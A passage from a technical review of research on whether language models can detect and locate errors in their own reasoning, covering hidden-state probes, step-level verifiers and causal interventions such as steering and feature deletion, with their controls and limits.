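The cutoff doesn't explain the difference between the types of failure. The probe scored a solution with a point of no return higher than a near miss 76% of the time. After adjustment for length, difficulty and two other variables, the gap in miss rates was still 12.5 points for the 8B model, though only 3.7 for the 4B model. One likely reason is that the outcome of a near miss is still uncertain at the end, while a model past the point of no return almost always fails. A probe that partly detects uncertainty would catch near misses more easily,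 just as the detectors that Tan and colleagues tested were better at catching errors that varied between samples.

A second probe read the same hidden states and ranked the two types in the opposite order, giving the solution with a point of no return a higher score only 40% of the time. Subhnil and colleagues had trained it on how often continuations of the wrong solutions succeeded, and by definition those continuations succeed more often at the end of a near miss. The labels therefore help explain the reversal, but they may not fully explain it, because the two probes also differed in other parts of their design. Since both rankings can be read from the same states, neither can be taken as the model's own assessment of which failure is worse.

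### A rule based on length

The researchers trained a probe on the labelled steps to find the point of no return. Given a finished solution, the probe picked one step, which counted as correct if it was within two steps of the label. They compared the probe with a rule that always picks a step the same fraction of the way through the solution. This rule does well because the point of no return usually comes late, at a median of 70% of the way through for the 4B model.

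On 2,289 new solutions from that model, the rule scored 46.9% and the probe averaged 46.3%. The probe did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs. For the 8B model, the researchers tested only a probe trained on success rates, which reached at best 42.9%, against 50.3% for the rule. Without the rule for comparison, a hit rate of 46% could look like a real ability to find errors.

The probes contained slightly more information than these figures suggest. The average of five probes beat the rule by 2.6 points under one training setting, though its 1.7-point lead under another could have been due to chance. The labels may also be too noisy for a probe to do much better, and nobody knows what score a perfect method could reach against them. They come from only 4 to 16 continuations per step, and two separate sets of continuations gave different failure types for 84 of 815 solutions. A mistake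 in recording token positions added more noise, because the state recorded for the last step came from an earlier step in about half of the solutions.

### What a probe cannot see in advance

There is also a logical limit on finding the point of no return while the model is still writing. Consider two invented solutions that are identical up to step 3. The table shows the chance of success from each step:

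| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First solution | .60 | .50 | .05 | .30 | .02 | .00 |
| Second solution | .60 | .50 | .05 | .03 | .01 | .00 |

The first solution partly recovers at step 4, so its point of no return is step 5. The second never recovers, and its point of no return is step 3. A probe given only the first three steps gets the same input in both cases, so it can't distinguish them, however much training data it had.

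Subhnil and colleagues prove more generally that a probe can recover $V_t^{*}$ exactly from the first *t* steps only if $V_t^{*}$ is the same for all wrong solutions that begin with those steps. If it varies, the probe could still estimate its average over those solutions. They didn't measure how much $V_t^{*}$ varies in practice, and they state that the proof doesn't explain their localization results. Their main localization probe read the whole solution, including the later steps.

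The failure of these probes is mostly evidence against using the point of no return as a target, and much weaker evidence against self-knowledge. Whether a step is a point of no return depends on what the model would do in other continuations, so a model could have an accurate signal that step 2 of the egg solution is invalid without having one that marks step 3 as the point of no return.

The definition also favours errors that the model fails to repair. If a model notices a mistake and fixes it, the solution usually ends correctly and is excluded from the test. As with Lu's conflict cases, the test therefore overrepresents cases where the ability being tested has already failed. A fairer test would train probes on human labels for the first invalid step and compare them with the same length rule.

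For the 8B model, the first probe's predicted chance of a right answer was about half a percentage point lower at the point of no return than at steps in similar positions. There was no detectable difference for the 4B model.

### Verifiers that read the text

A verifier that reads a finished solution can see the later steps when it judges a step. ProcessBench has been the usual test of such verifiers since 2025. Its problems range from grade-school arithmetic to mathematical olympiads, and the verifier must name the first wrong step or report that every step is correct. *GPRM* (2026) describes PRMBench as a test of finding every wrong step, and Agent Error Bench as a test of finding the earliest critical error in an AI agent's actions.

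Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LSR-Ben*, ran several verifiers on ProcessBench and on their own set of 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems. The F1 scores were:

| Verifier | ProcessBench | LSR-Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 84.4 | 64.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 81.0 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.7 | 39.8 |

The fourth is a process reward model trained on mathematics, and the others are general models that reasoned at length before judging. Newer models may score higher.

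The drop outside mathematics may be partly due to solution length, which averaged 13.7 steps in LSR-Ben and 7.1 in ProcessBench. Suppose a verifier has an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting each valid step. It would pass 70% of correct seven-step solutions but only 49% of correct 14-step ones, even though it judges single steps equally well in both.

Verifiers also often correctly judge a solution flawed but name the wrong step. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) lists this as a separate kind of failure from accepting a flawed solution or rejecting a sound one. With extended reasoning off, GPT-5.5 objected to a step before the first real error in 41.7% of LSR-Ben's flawed solutions and missed the first error in another 18.1%, so it named the exact step in about 40%. A test of verdicts alone would have counted the 41.7% as successes.

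Kong and colleagues found a similar gap on 888 proofs in advanced mathematics. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% when its explanation and location of the error also had to match the experts' analysis. About a quarter of its correct rejections came with a reason or location that didn't match. The average drop across 11 models was 12.3 points. Another language model did the matching, and its judgements agreed with human experts' 96.7% of the time. The score combines location and explanation, so some models may have found the right step but explained the error badly.

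Among 11 models, those that wrote better proofs also rejected more invalid ones, with a rank correlation of .78 on a matched set of problems, but they tended to accept fewer valid ones (−.49). The first correlation may therefore partly reflect a stricter threshold rather than a better ability to tell valid proofs from invalid ones, and the sample is too small to separate these explanations.

### Dividing the reasoning into steps

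*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether models could find errors in their own wrong solutions. Eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters solved mathematics, science and common-sense problems in two ways. In the first, the model wrote one complete step at a time and later gave the number of the first wrong step. In the second, it reasoned in ordinary continuous text and later quoted the faulty passage.

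The researchers then cut off each solution just before the place the model had named and checked whether the part they kept contained an error. It had no errors in 60% to 80% of the solutions written in steps, compared with 30% to 45% of those in continuous text. In continuous text, models tended to point to a passage after the first mistake.

This score is lenient, because a model that always named the first step would get 100%. The larger models didn't do this. Their choices clustered around the reference step, while smaller models more often chose a step that was too late. A bigger problem is that the two conditions differ in more than structure. They used different solutions, and giving a step number is easier than quoting the right passage.

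The labels marking the first error are also uncertain. They came from three other language models, and when these disagreed, the researchers used the earliest error chosen. For solutions written in steps, all three models chose the same step 51% of the time and came within two steps of one another 85% of the time. For continuous text, they agreed only 58% of the time, even when choices within a tenth of the solution's length counted as agreement. Less reliable labels would lower the measured score for continuous text even if the tested models located errors equally well in both formats.

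The models in this comparison were told that their answer was wrong, so the experiment measured localization without detection. In a second experiment, they first had to judge whether the answer was correct, and sometimes they labeled it wrong but then found no faulty step. Samanta and colleagues treated this disagreement as a sign of a false alarm and went back to the model's first answer. They did the same when the model ran out of attempts. This kept many right answers from being replaced with wrong ones, and self-correction then produced a net gain in nearly every round.

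### Errors that surface later

A verifier that works forwards through a solution checks whether each step follows from the question and the earlier steps. The first step it rejects may only be where an earlier mistake becomes visible. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, published in September 2026 by Wang, Yang and colleagues, gives a medical example about a boy with type 1 diabetes. Step 2 makes an unsupported claim about what damaged his pancreas. Steps 3 and 4 describe plausible immune mechanisms. A verifier working forwards located the error at step 5, the only step with an obvious absurdity, "furosemide-producing beta cells" (furosemide is a drug, and beta cells make insulin).

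The paper's method also checks whether each step supports the next one. When it finds a problem, it lists the steps that might have caused it, rewrites each in turn and checks whether the inconsistency goes away. The paper proves that looking ahead can reveal a problem sooner than working forwards. The proof doesn't show that the method finds the source of the problem, because that depends on how well the rewriting and the final choice work.

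When the researchers inserted errors into medical solutions, the method identified the exact source 8 to 15 percentage points more often than the forward verifier did, depending on the model. It also accepted 2 to 11 points fewer of the sound solutions, so some of the gain could come from flagging errors more readily. On an arithmetic task of adjustable length, the method had no advantage on the shortest problems (98.4 against 99.4) but a clear one on the longest (56.5 against 46.6). This fits the idea that the advantage grows when an error can spread through more steps, but the forward verifier's near-perfect score on the short problems left little room for improvement.

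### Wrong plans carried out correctly

Some reasoning errors don't produce a false statement. The model in *Detection Is Not Enough* answered the egg problem with 16 × 3 = 48, 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41 and 2 × 41 = 82. Every equation is true, but the plan is wrong from the start. No false equation appeared in 67.1% of this model's wrong solutions to grade-school problems.

Hegde built a detector that checked each solution for internal consistency by testing whether the equations were true, whether the solution used the numbers in the question, and whether each step used only values that were given or already derived. Its AUROC was .741 overall, but it flagged only 12% of solutions with a wrong plan, compared with 18.3% of correct solutions.

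A wrong plan can still leave an inconsistency in the solution. Here the woman sells 41 eggs when her ducks laid 16, and a verifier that tracked what the numbers stood for would detect this. Hegde likewise describes the result as a limit of the evidence the detector used. The detector used only the written solution, so the result doesn't rule out a signal in the hidden states. The model, LLaMA-2-7B-chat, is old and weak, and got 28% of its first answers right.

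Stronger models still choose wrong plans. In tests by Kong and colleagues, GPT-5.5 most often failed to prove a theorem because it misread the problem or pursued the wrong goal (41 of 94 failures). It may be better at catching such errors when it verifies other proofs, since they accounted for only 11 of the 112 invalid proofs it accepted. But that count also depends on how many of the proofs it checked contained such errors.

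A misreading can be impossible to find from the steps alone. *Theoria* (2026) gives the example of reading "at most" as "at least", after which every step can follow correctly from the one before. The verifier has to reread the question, and if it is the same model that wrote the steps, it may misread the question in the same way.

Hegde therefore tested each solution with a program that turned it into a formula, changed one number in the question, and compared the formula's result with the model's answer to the changed question. When the program raised the price of an egg from 2 to 5 dollars, the formula from the wrong solution gave 205, while the model answered 450. This mismatch counted against the solution.

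The test rejected 83.6% of wrong solutions, but also 45.5% of right ones, mostly because the model often got the changed question wrong. Passing was more informative than failing, since 60.6% of the solutions that passed were right, compared with 31.6% of all solutions tested. The test does not identify the faulty step, and a model that applies the same wrong plan to the original and changed questions will pass. Of the 180 solutions with a wrong plan, 40 passed.

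## Intervening on the internal signal

Most of the studies so far read a model's hidden states without changing them, so they can't establish whether the model uses the information a probe finds. Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers, *a* and *b*, that are both high when an answer is right, and later layers use only *b* to decide whether to keep the answer. A probe can predict the decision well from *a*, but setting *a* to zero doesn't change the decision.

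### Three operations and their controls

Let *h* be a hidden state and *w* a direction of length 1, such as a probe's rescaled weights. Researchers mainly change the state in one of three ways:

- **Add the direction**, which they call steering: $h' = h + \alpha w$, where α sets the strength.
- **Delete it**, by removing whatever part of the state lies along it: $h' = h - (w\cdot h)\,w$.
- **Swap its value** with the value from another run, whose state is $h_s$: $h' = h + (w\cdot h_s - w\cdot h)\,w$. They can also swap the whole state.

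A large enough push in any direction can disturb a model, so steering experiments need a comparison with random pushes of the same size. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), which steers models between "yes" and "no", draws a new random direction for each example, at right angles to the probe's. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) found that random pushes shorter than the hidden state had no effect on the model's refusals, but one longer random push partly broke the refusals.

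The equivalent control for deletion is to remove the same number of random features and record how much of the state each deletion removes. For swaps, researchers need donor states that should change nothing, such as one from an identical run, and donor states from unrelated positions.

All three operations need a check that the text stays coherent, because a model that produces gibberish will also stop giving its old answer. They also need evidence that the intervention can change the output at all, because otherwise a lack of effect is uninformative.

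### Deleting the features behind a truth probe

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied deletion to a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B. They gave the model factual statements and told it to respond incorrectly with "True" or "False". The probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of .98.

They divided the hidden state into features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates each state as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of 16,384. They then ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each one. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings, though that is more than the roughly two expected by chance.

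Deleting different sets of features changed the model's answer in these shares of cases:

| Deleted from the state | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 features to which the output is most sensitive | 5.4% |
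| 16 random features | 0.8% |

In the paper's main result, deleting features shared by the probe and the model changed up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe weights heavily and 1% for random ones. The 27% came from deleting 54 shared features, and deleting 16 changed only 13% of answers. When the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% versus 8.5%.

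The controls are fairly good. Every output was still "True" or "False", and deleting the shared features changed next-token probabilities only slightly. The size of the deletion doesn't explain the result, since the features most aligned with the probe made up more than twice as much of the state as the shared ones.

Despite the paper's title, the first two rows of the table are evidence that the model uses much of what this probe reads. The method that failed picked features by the probe's weights alone, which ignores how active each feature is.

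It is less clear what the features do. On 800 statements, deleting the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and four from "False" to "True", which the researchers take as a sign of causal control. But the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements, so there were far more "True" answers to change. The deletion changed 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" ones. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so most of the changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The features influence the answer, but they might carry a tendency to say "True" as much as a representation of truth.

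Tiwari and colleagues left out another common kind of probe, a logistic regression, because the features it relied on depended on an arbitrary choice of regularization, the penalty on large weights. The probe's accuracy on its training data stayed at 98% or more whatever the penalty, but its top 30 features under the strongest penalty had almost no overlap with its top 30 under no penalty. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) argues that probes without a penalty tend to favour features that fail under intervention. One of its tests takes a prompt about someone born in the 1920s, replaces its value along a probe's direction with the value from a prompt about someone born in the 1980s, and checks whether the model's predicted decade shifts.

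### Steering towards correct answers

A more ambitious test is to push a model towards correctness and see whether it gets more answers right. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only three million parameters so that they could search it thoroughly. The model plays an arithmetic game in which it must combine some of six numbers to reach a target. Given 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, it might try 6 × 75 = 450, go back, then find 10 × 50 = 500 and 500 − 75 = 425. A program can check after every step whether the target is still reachable, so each step has an exact label.

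Early in the model's working, probes on the attention heads, the other components and the main hidden state could all predict better than chance whether the final answer would be right, and their AUROC rose to about .94 by the end. Near the end, the model has usually written out whether it reached the target, so some of the .94 probably comes from detecting that written result.

The researchers then steered with the probes' weights, with differences between average states, and with vectors trained directly to make right answers more likely. Three of the results for the attention heads, on 256 problems each, were:

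| Direction | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Trained directly | 5 | 3 |
| Difference of averages | 5 | 4 |
| Probe, all 22 attention heads | 3 | 7 |

Effects on the next step were also small and mixed. Steering sometimes kept the target reachable and sometimes made it unreachable. Reversing the direction or choosing heads at random made no consistent difference, and steering at more points mostly spoiled more answers.

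This is a fairly informative null result. The model got 71% of its answers right without steering, so there was room to improve. The best result in the table is a gain of 0.8 points, with a 95% interval from about −1.4 to 2.9, which rules out a large benefit for that setting. Steering also changed how long the model's working was and how often it backtracked, so it did affect the model's behavior. But the researchers tested each steering strength on only 16 problems, so they may have missed a better one.

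Kirin got a similar result in a model with 2.6 billion parameters, after checking that the intervention worked properly. A push of zero strength reproduced the original text exactly, and stronger pushes had larger effects, which lasted about 32 tokens. Kirin then tried seven methods of choosing a direction, and none consistently raised the success rate. One method, reinforcement learning, raised the reward during training, but on 12 new tasks it did no better than a random direction of the same size. Twelve tasks are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

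Kazei tested two interventions on the internal state of one small model, Qwen3-1.7B. Pushing the state along a refusal direction, by 0.9 times the state's own length, made 97% of previously wrong answers open with the wording of a refusal. Pushing along a correctness direction had no comparable effect, and the few changes didn't depend on whether the push was toward or away from correctness. Since the procedure worked for refusals, a faulty procedure probably doesn't explain this result. Kazei suggests that the results differ because a model can always begin a refusal but may not have the fact that a right answer requires.

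A strong signal in the hidden states doesn't guarantee that steering will work for other behaviours either. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) looked at 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relation between how far apart the average hidden states were and how well steering worked.

If an intervention on a correctness signal doesn't raise accuracy, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the signal. Kirin compares the signal to a fuel gauge, since pushing the needle doesn't fill the tank, but a driver whose gauge is stuck on full won't stop for petrol. If a model uses the signal to decide when to backtrack or withdraw an answer, pushing the signal towards "correct" should make the model do so less often, and accuracy could fall. It would be better to measure backtracking or withdrawals. Nwadike and colleagues counted how often their model backtracked and found no common pattern.

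### Removing the error from the text

Goel and colleagues changed the text instead of the hidden states. They inserted a wrong result into chains of arithmetic, and when their probe detected it, the model regenerated the previous step and continued from the new version. The probe fired on 96% to 100% of the corrupted chains before the replacement and 32% to 39% after it, but accuracy did not rise correspondingly. They conclude that the signal does not necessarily cause the wrong answers directly, and claim only that the error is decodable.

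However, the models got only 23% to 31% of the uncorrupted chains right, and the inserted errors lowered this by 4 to 8 points, so a perfect repair would have gained only that much. For Qwen2.5-3B, the published counts for 65 chains add up to 21 answers corrected and 16 made wrong. The net gain is 7.7 points, with a 95% interval from about −11 to 26, which is compatible with both full recovery and no recovery.

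Even a clear gain wouldn't have settled the question. Replacing the step changes both the probe's signal and the numbers the model calculates with, and either change could have caused the improvement.

### Whether answering and knowing share components

Interventions can also test whether two outputs depend on the same parts of a model. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied this test to a model's answer and an estimate of whether the model knows the answer. The estimate came from a probe on the last layer at the end of the question, trained to predict the share of 32 sampled answers that were right.

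In one experiment, they blanked out the subject of a question, such as the name in "What is the religion of Abdullah Ahmad Badawi?" They then restored the original hidden state at one location at a time. Let *m* be the probability of the right answer's first token and *p* the probe's score. If the same parts serve both, a restoration should recover the same proportion of each:

$$\frac{m_{\text{restored}}-m_{\text{blank}}}{m_{\text{original}}-m_{\text{blank}}}=\frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{blank}}}{p_{\text{original}}-p_{\text{blank}}}$$

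Suppose that blanking lowers *m* from .8 to .2 and *p* from .9 to .5. If a restoration brings *p* back to .7, *p* has recovered half of its loss, so *m* should recover half of its own and rise to .5. In most cases across eight models, this rule explained over 60% of the variance in *m*. In another experiment, where the researchers set the output of one component at a time to zero, the rule explained less (a median of 33%) but did better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and question set.

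Teplica and colleagues conclude that the estimate comes mainly from the question-answering process, which they call "uncertainty introspection". The results are good evidence that the estimate and the question-answering process depend on largely the same locations, but a shared input could produce much of that pattern. For example, a probe that only recognised familiar names would also lose its signal when the name disappeared, and regain it wherever the restored state carried the name.

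The restoration experiment also left out questions on which the model gave the right answer a probability of 5% or less. Those include the confident errors, where the answer and the estimate are most likely to conflict. The study doesn't test whether the model uses the estimate, because it didn't include changing the estimate to see whether a decision depended on it.

### When an intervention changes nothing

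*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) reports an inconclusive null result. The study gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers. Just before the model first named a wrong candidate, one probe identified that candidate 97% of the time. A second probe identified the eventual answer 22% of the time, compared with 19% by chance.

To test whether such signals control the output, the researchers steered the model's state at layer 20 by adding a vector 40% as long as the state. They had decided in advance to check that steering towards a different candidate at the point where the model writes its final answer would change that answer. Steering changed none of the 400 answers.

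The intervention had no effect in 400 cases at the position where an effect should have been easiest to produce. That already puts the true rate there below about 1%, so more data would not have helped. At other positions, it changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases. Han and colleagues called the experiment uninterpretable and drew no causal conclusion in either direction. Without the check at the easiest position, the small effects elsewhere could have been mistaken for evidence that the model doesn't use the signal.

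Swapping whole states in the same model had a large effect. The researchers replaced the state just before one candidate's name with the state from just before another's:

| Donor state | Model names the other candidate |
|---|---|
| From before the other candidate's name | 70.0% |
| From a random position | 8.6% |
| From another mention of the same candidate | 0.6% |
| Noise of the same size | 0.3% |

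The final answer changed in only 0.5% of the swaps. Han and colleagues treat the experiment as exploratory and note that the state just before a word has to contain whatever information the model needs to write that word.

Even when the intervention method works, a null result can occur for reasons other than the model not using the signal. The model may hold a second copy of the information, as Gemma apparently did in the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues. The direction the researcher changes may be a poor match for the one the model uses. The outcome may also have no room to change, and accuracy had little room in the work by Goel and colleagues. A null result is evidence that the model doesn't use the signal only to the extent that the researcher has ruled out these explanations and can say how large an effect the test would have missed.

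A similar check can test whether a probe that finds nothing could have detected a signal. Han and colleagues added a known signal for the right answer to the hidden states, at a tenth of its full strength, and retrained the probe. The retrained probe identified the final answer 32% of the time, up from 22%. So the probe would have detected a signal of that form and size, though not necessarily one in another form.

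### When an intervention succeeds

If an intervention passes its controls, the change in the hidden state caused the change in the output, but this doesn't establish what the direction means. The tokens that Kazei's refusal direction favours most are versions of the word "as", because the model's refusals usually begin "As of my knowledge cutoff". When Kazei pushed wrong answers towards this opening, only about 30% ended as refusals. Forcing the model to begin with those words, without changing its hidden state, produced refusals at about the same rate. The direction seems to control an opening phrase, so it would be a mistake to call it the model's knowledge of its own ignorance.

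Quite different directions can also have the same effect. Kazei found three directions, at angles of 50 to 81 degrees to one another, that all produced refusal openings. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same problem more generally and concludes that behaviour alone doesn't justify saying a vector represents a particular concept.

An intervention can even work through a part of the network that is normally inactive. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with a network that has three hidden numbers. An input *x* sets them to (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is twice the second number plus the third. Normally the output is *x*, which comes entirely from the third number.

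If we replace the value along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 in a run with *x* = 3 with the value from a run with *x* = 7, the state changes from (3, 0, 3) to (5, 2, 3), and the output changes from 3 to 7. Swapping the third number instead would have the same effect on the output, although the network never uses the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 in normal operation.

One way to detect the problem is to drop the part of the direction that can't affect the output, here the first number, and repeat the swap. The output doesn't change, because the second number is 0 in both runs. Another way is to swap the whole state at that place. Swapping the first two numbers together gives (7, 0, 3), and the output stays at 3.

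*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) makes this comparison for a published example in a language model. Swapping one component's state along a single direction lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 46.7%, while swapping the component's whole state changed it by only 8%. A larger effect from the single direction does not prove an illusion, because a direction that the original researchers had validated showed the same pattern.

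For correctness, the most serious rival explanation is again the model's own judgement of its answer. If pushing a model's internal state along a direction makes it withdraw the answer 197 to 14 × 14, the direction could represent error, but it could also represent doubt, hedged wording or saying "no". Lu's four kinds of answer suggest a sharper test, which none of these studies ran. A researcher could take a right and a wrong answer to the same question that the model endorses equally, and swap only the value along the supposed correctness direction, because swapping the whole state could transfer the answer itself. If the direction represented self-judgement, its value would be nearly the same in both runs, so the swap should change little. If the model instead became more likely to withdraw the right answer and less likely to withdraw the wrong one, self-judgement could not easily explain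 the change.
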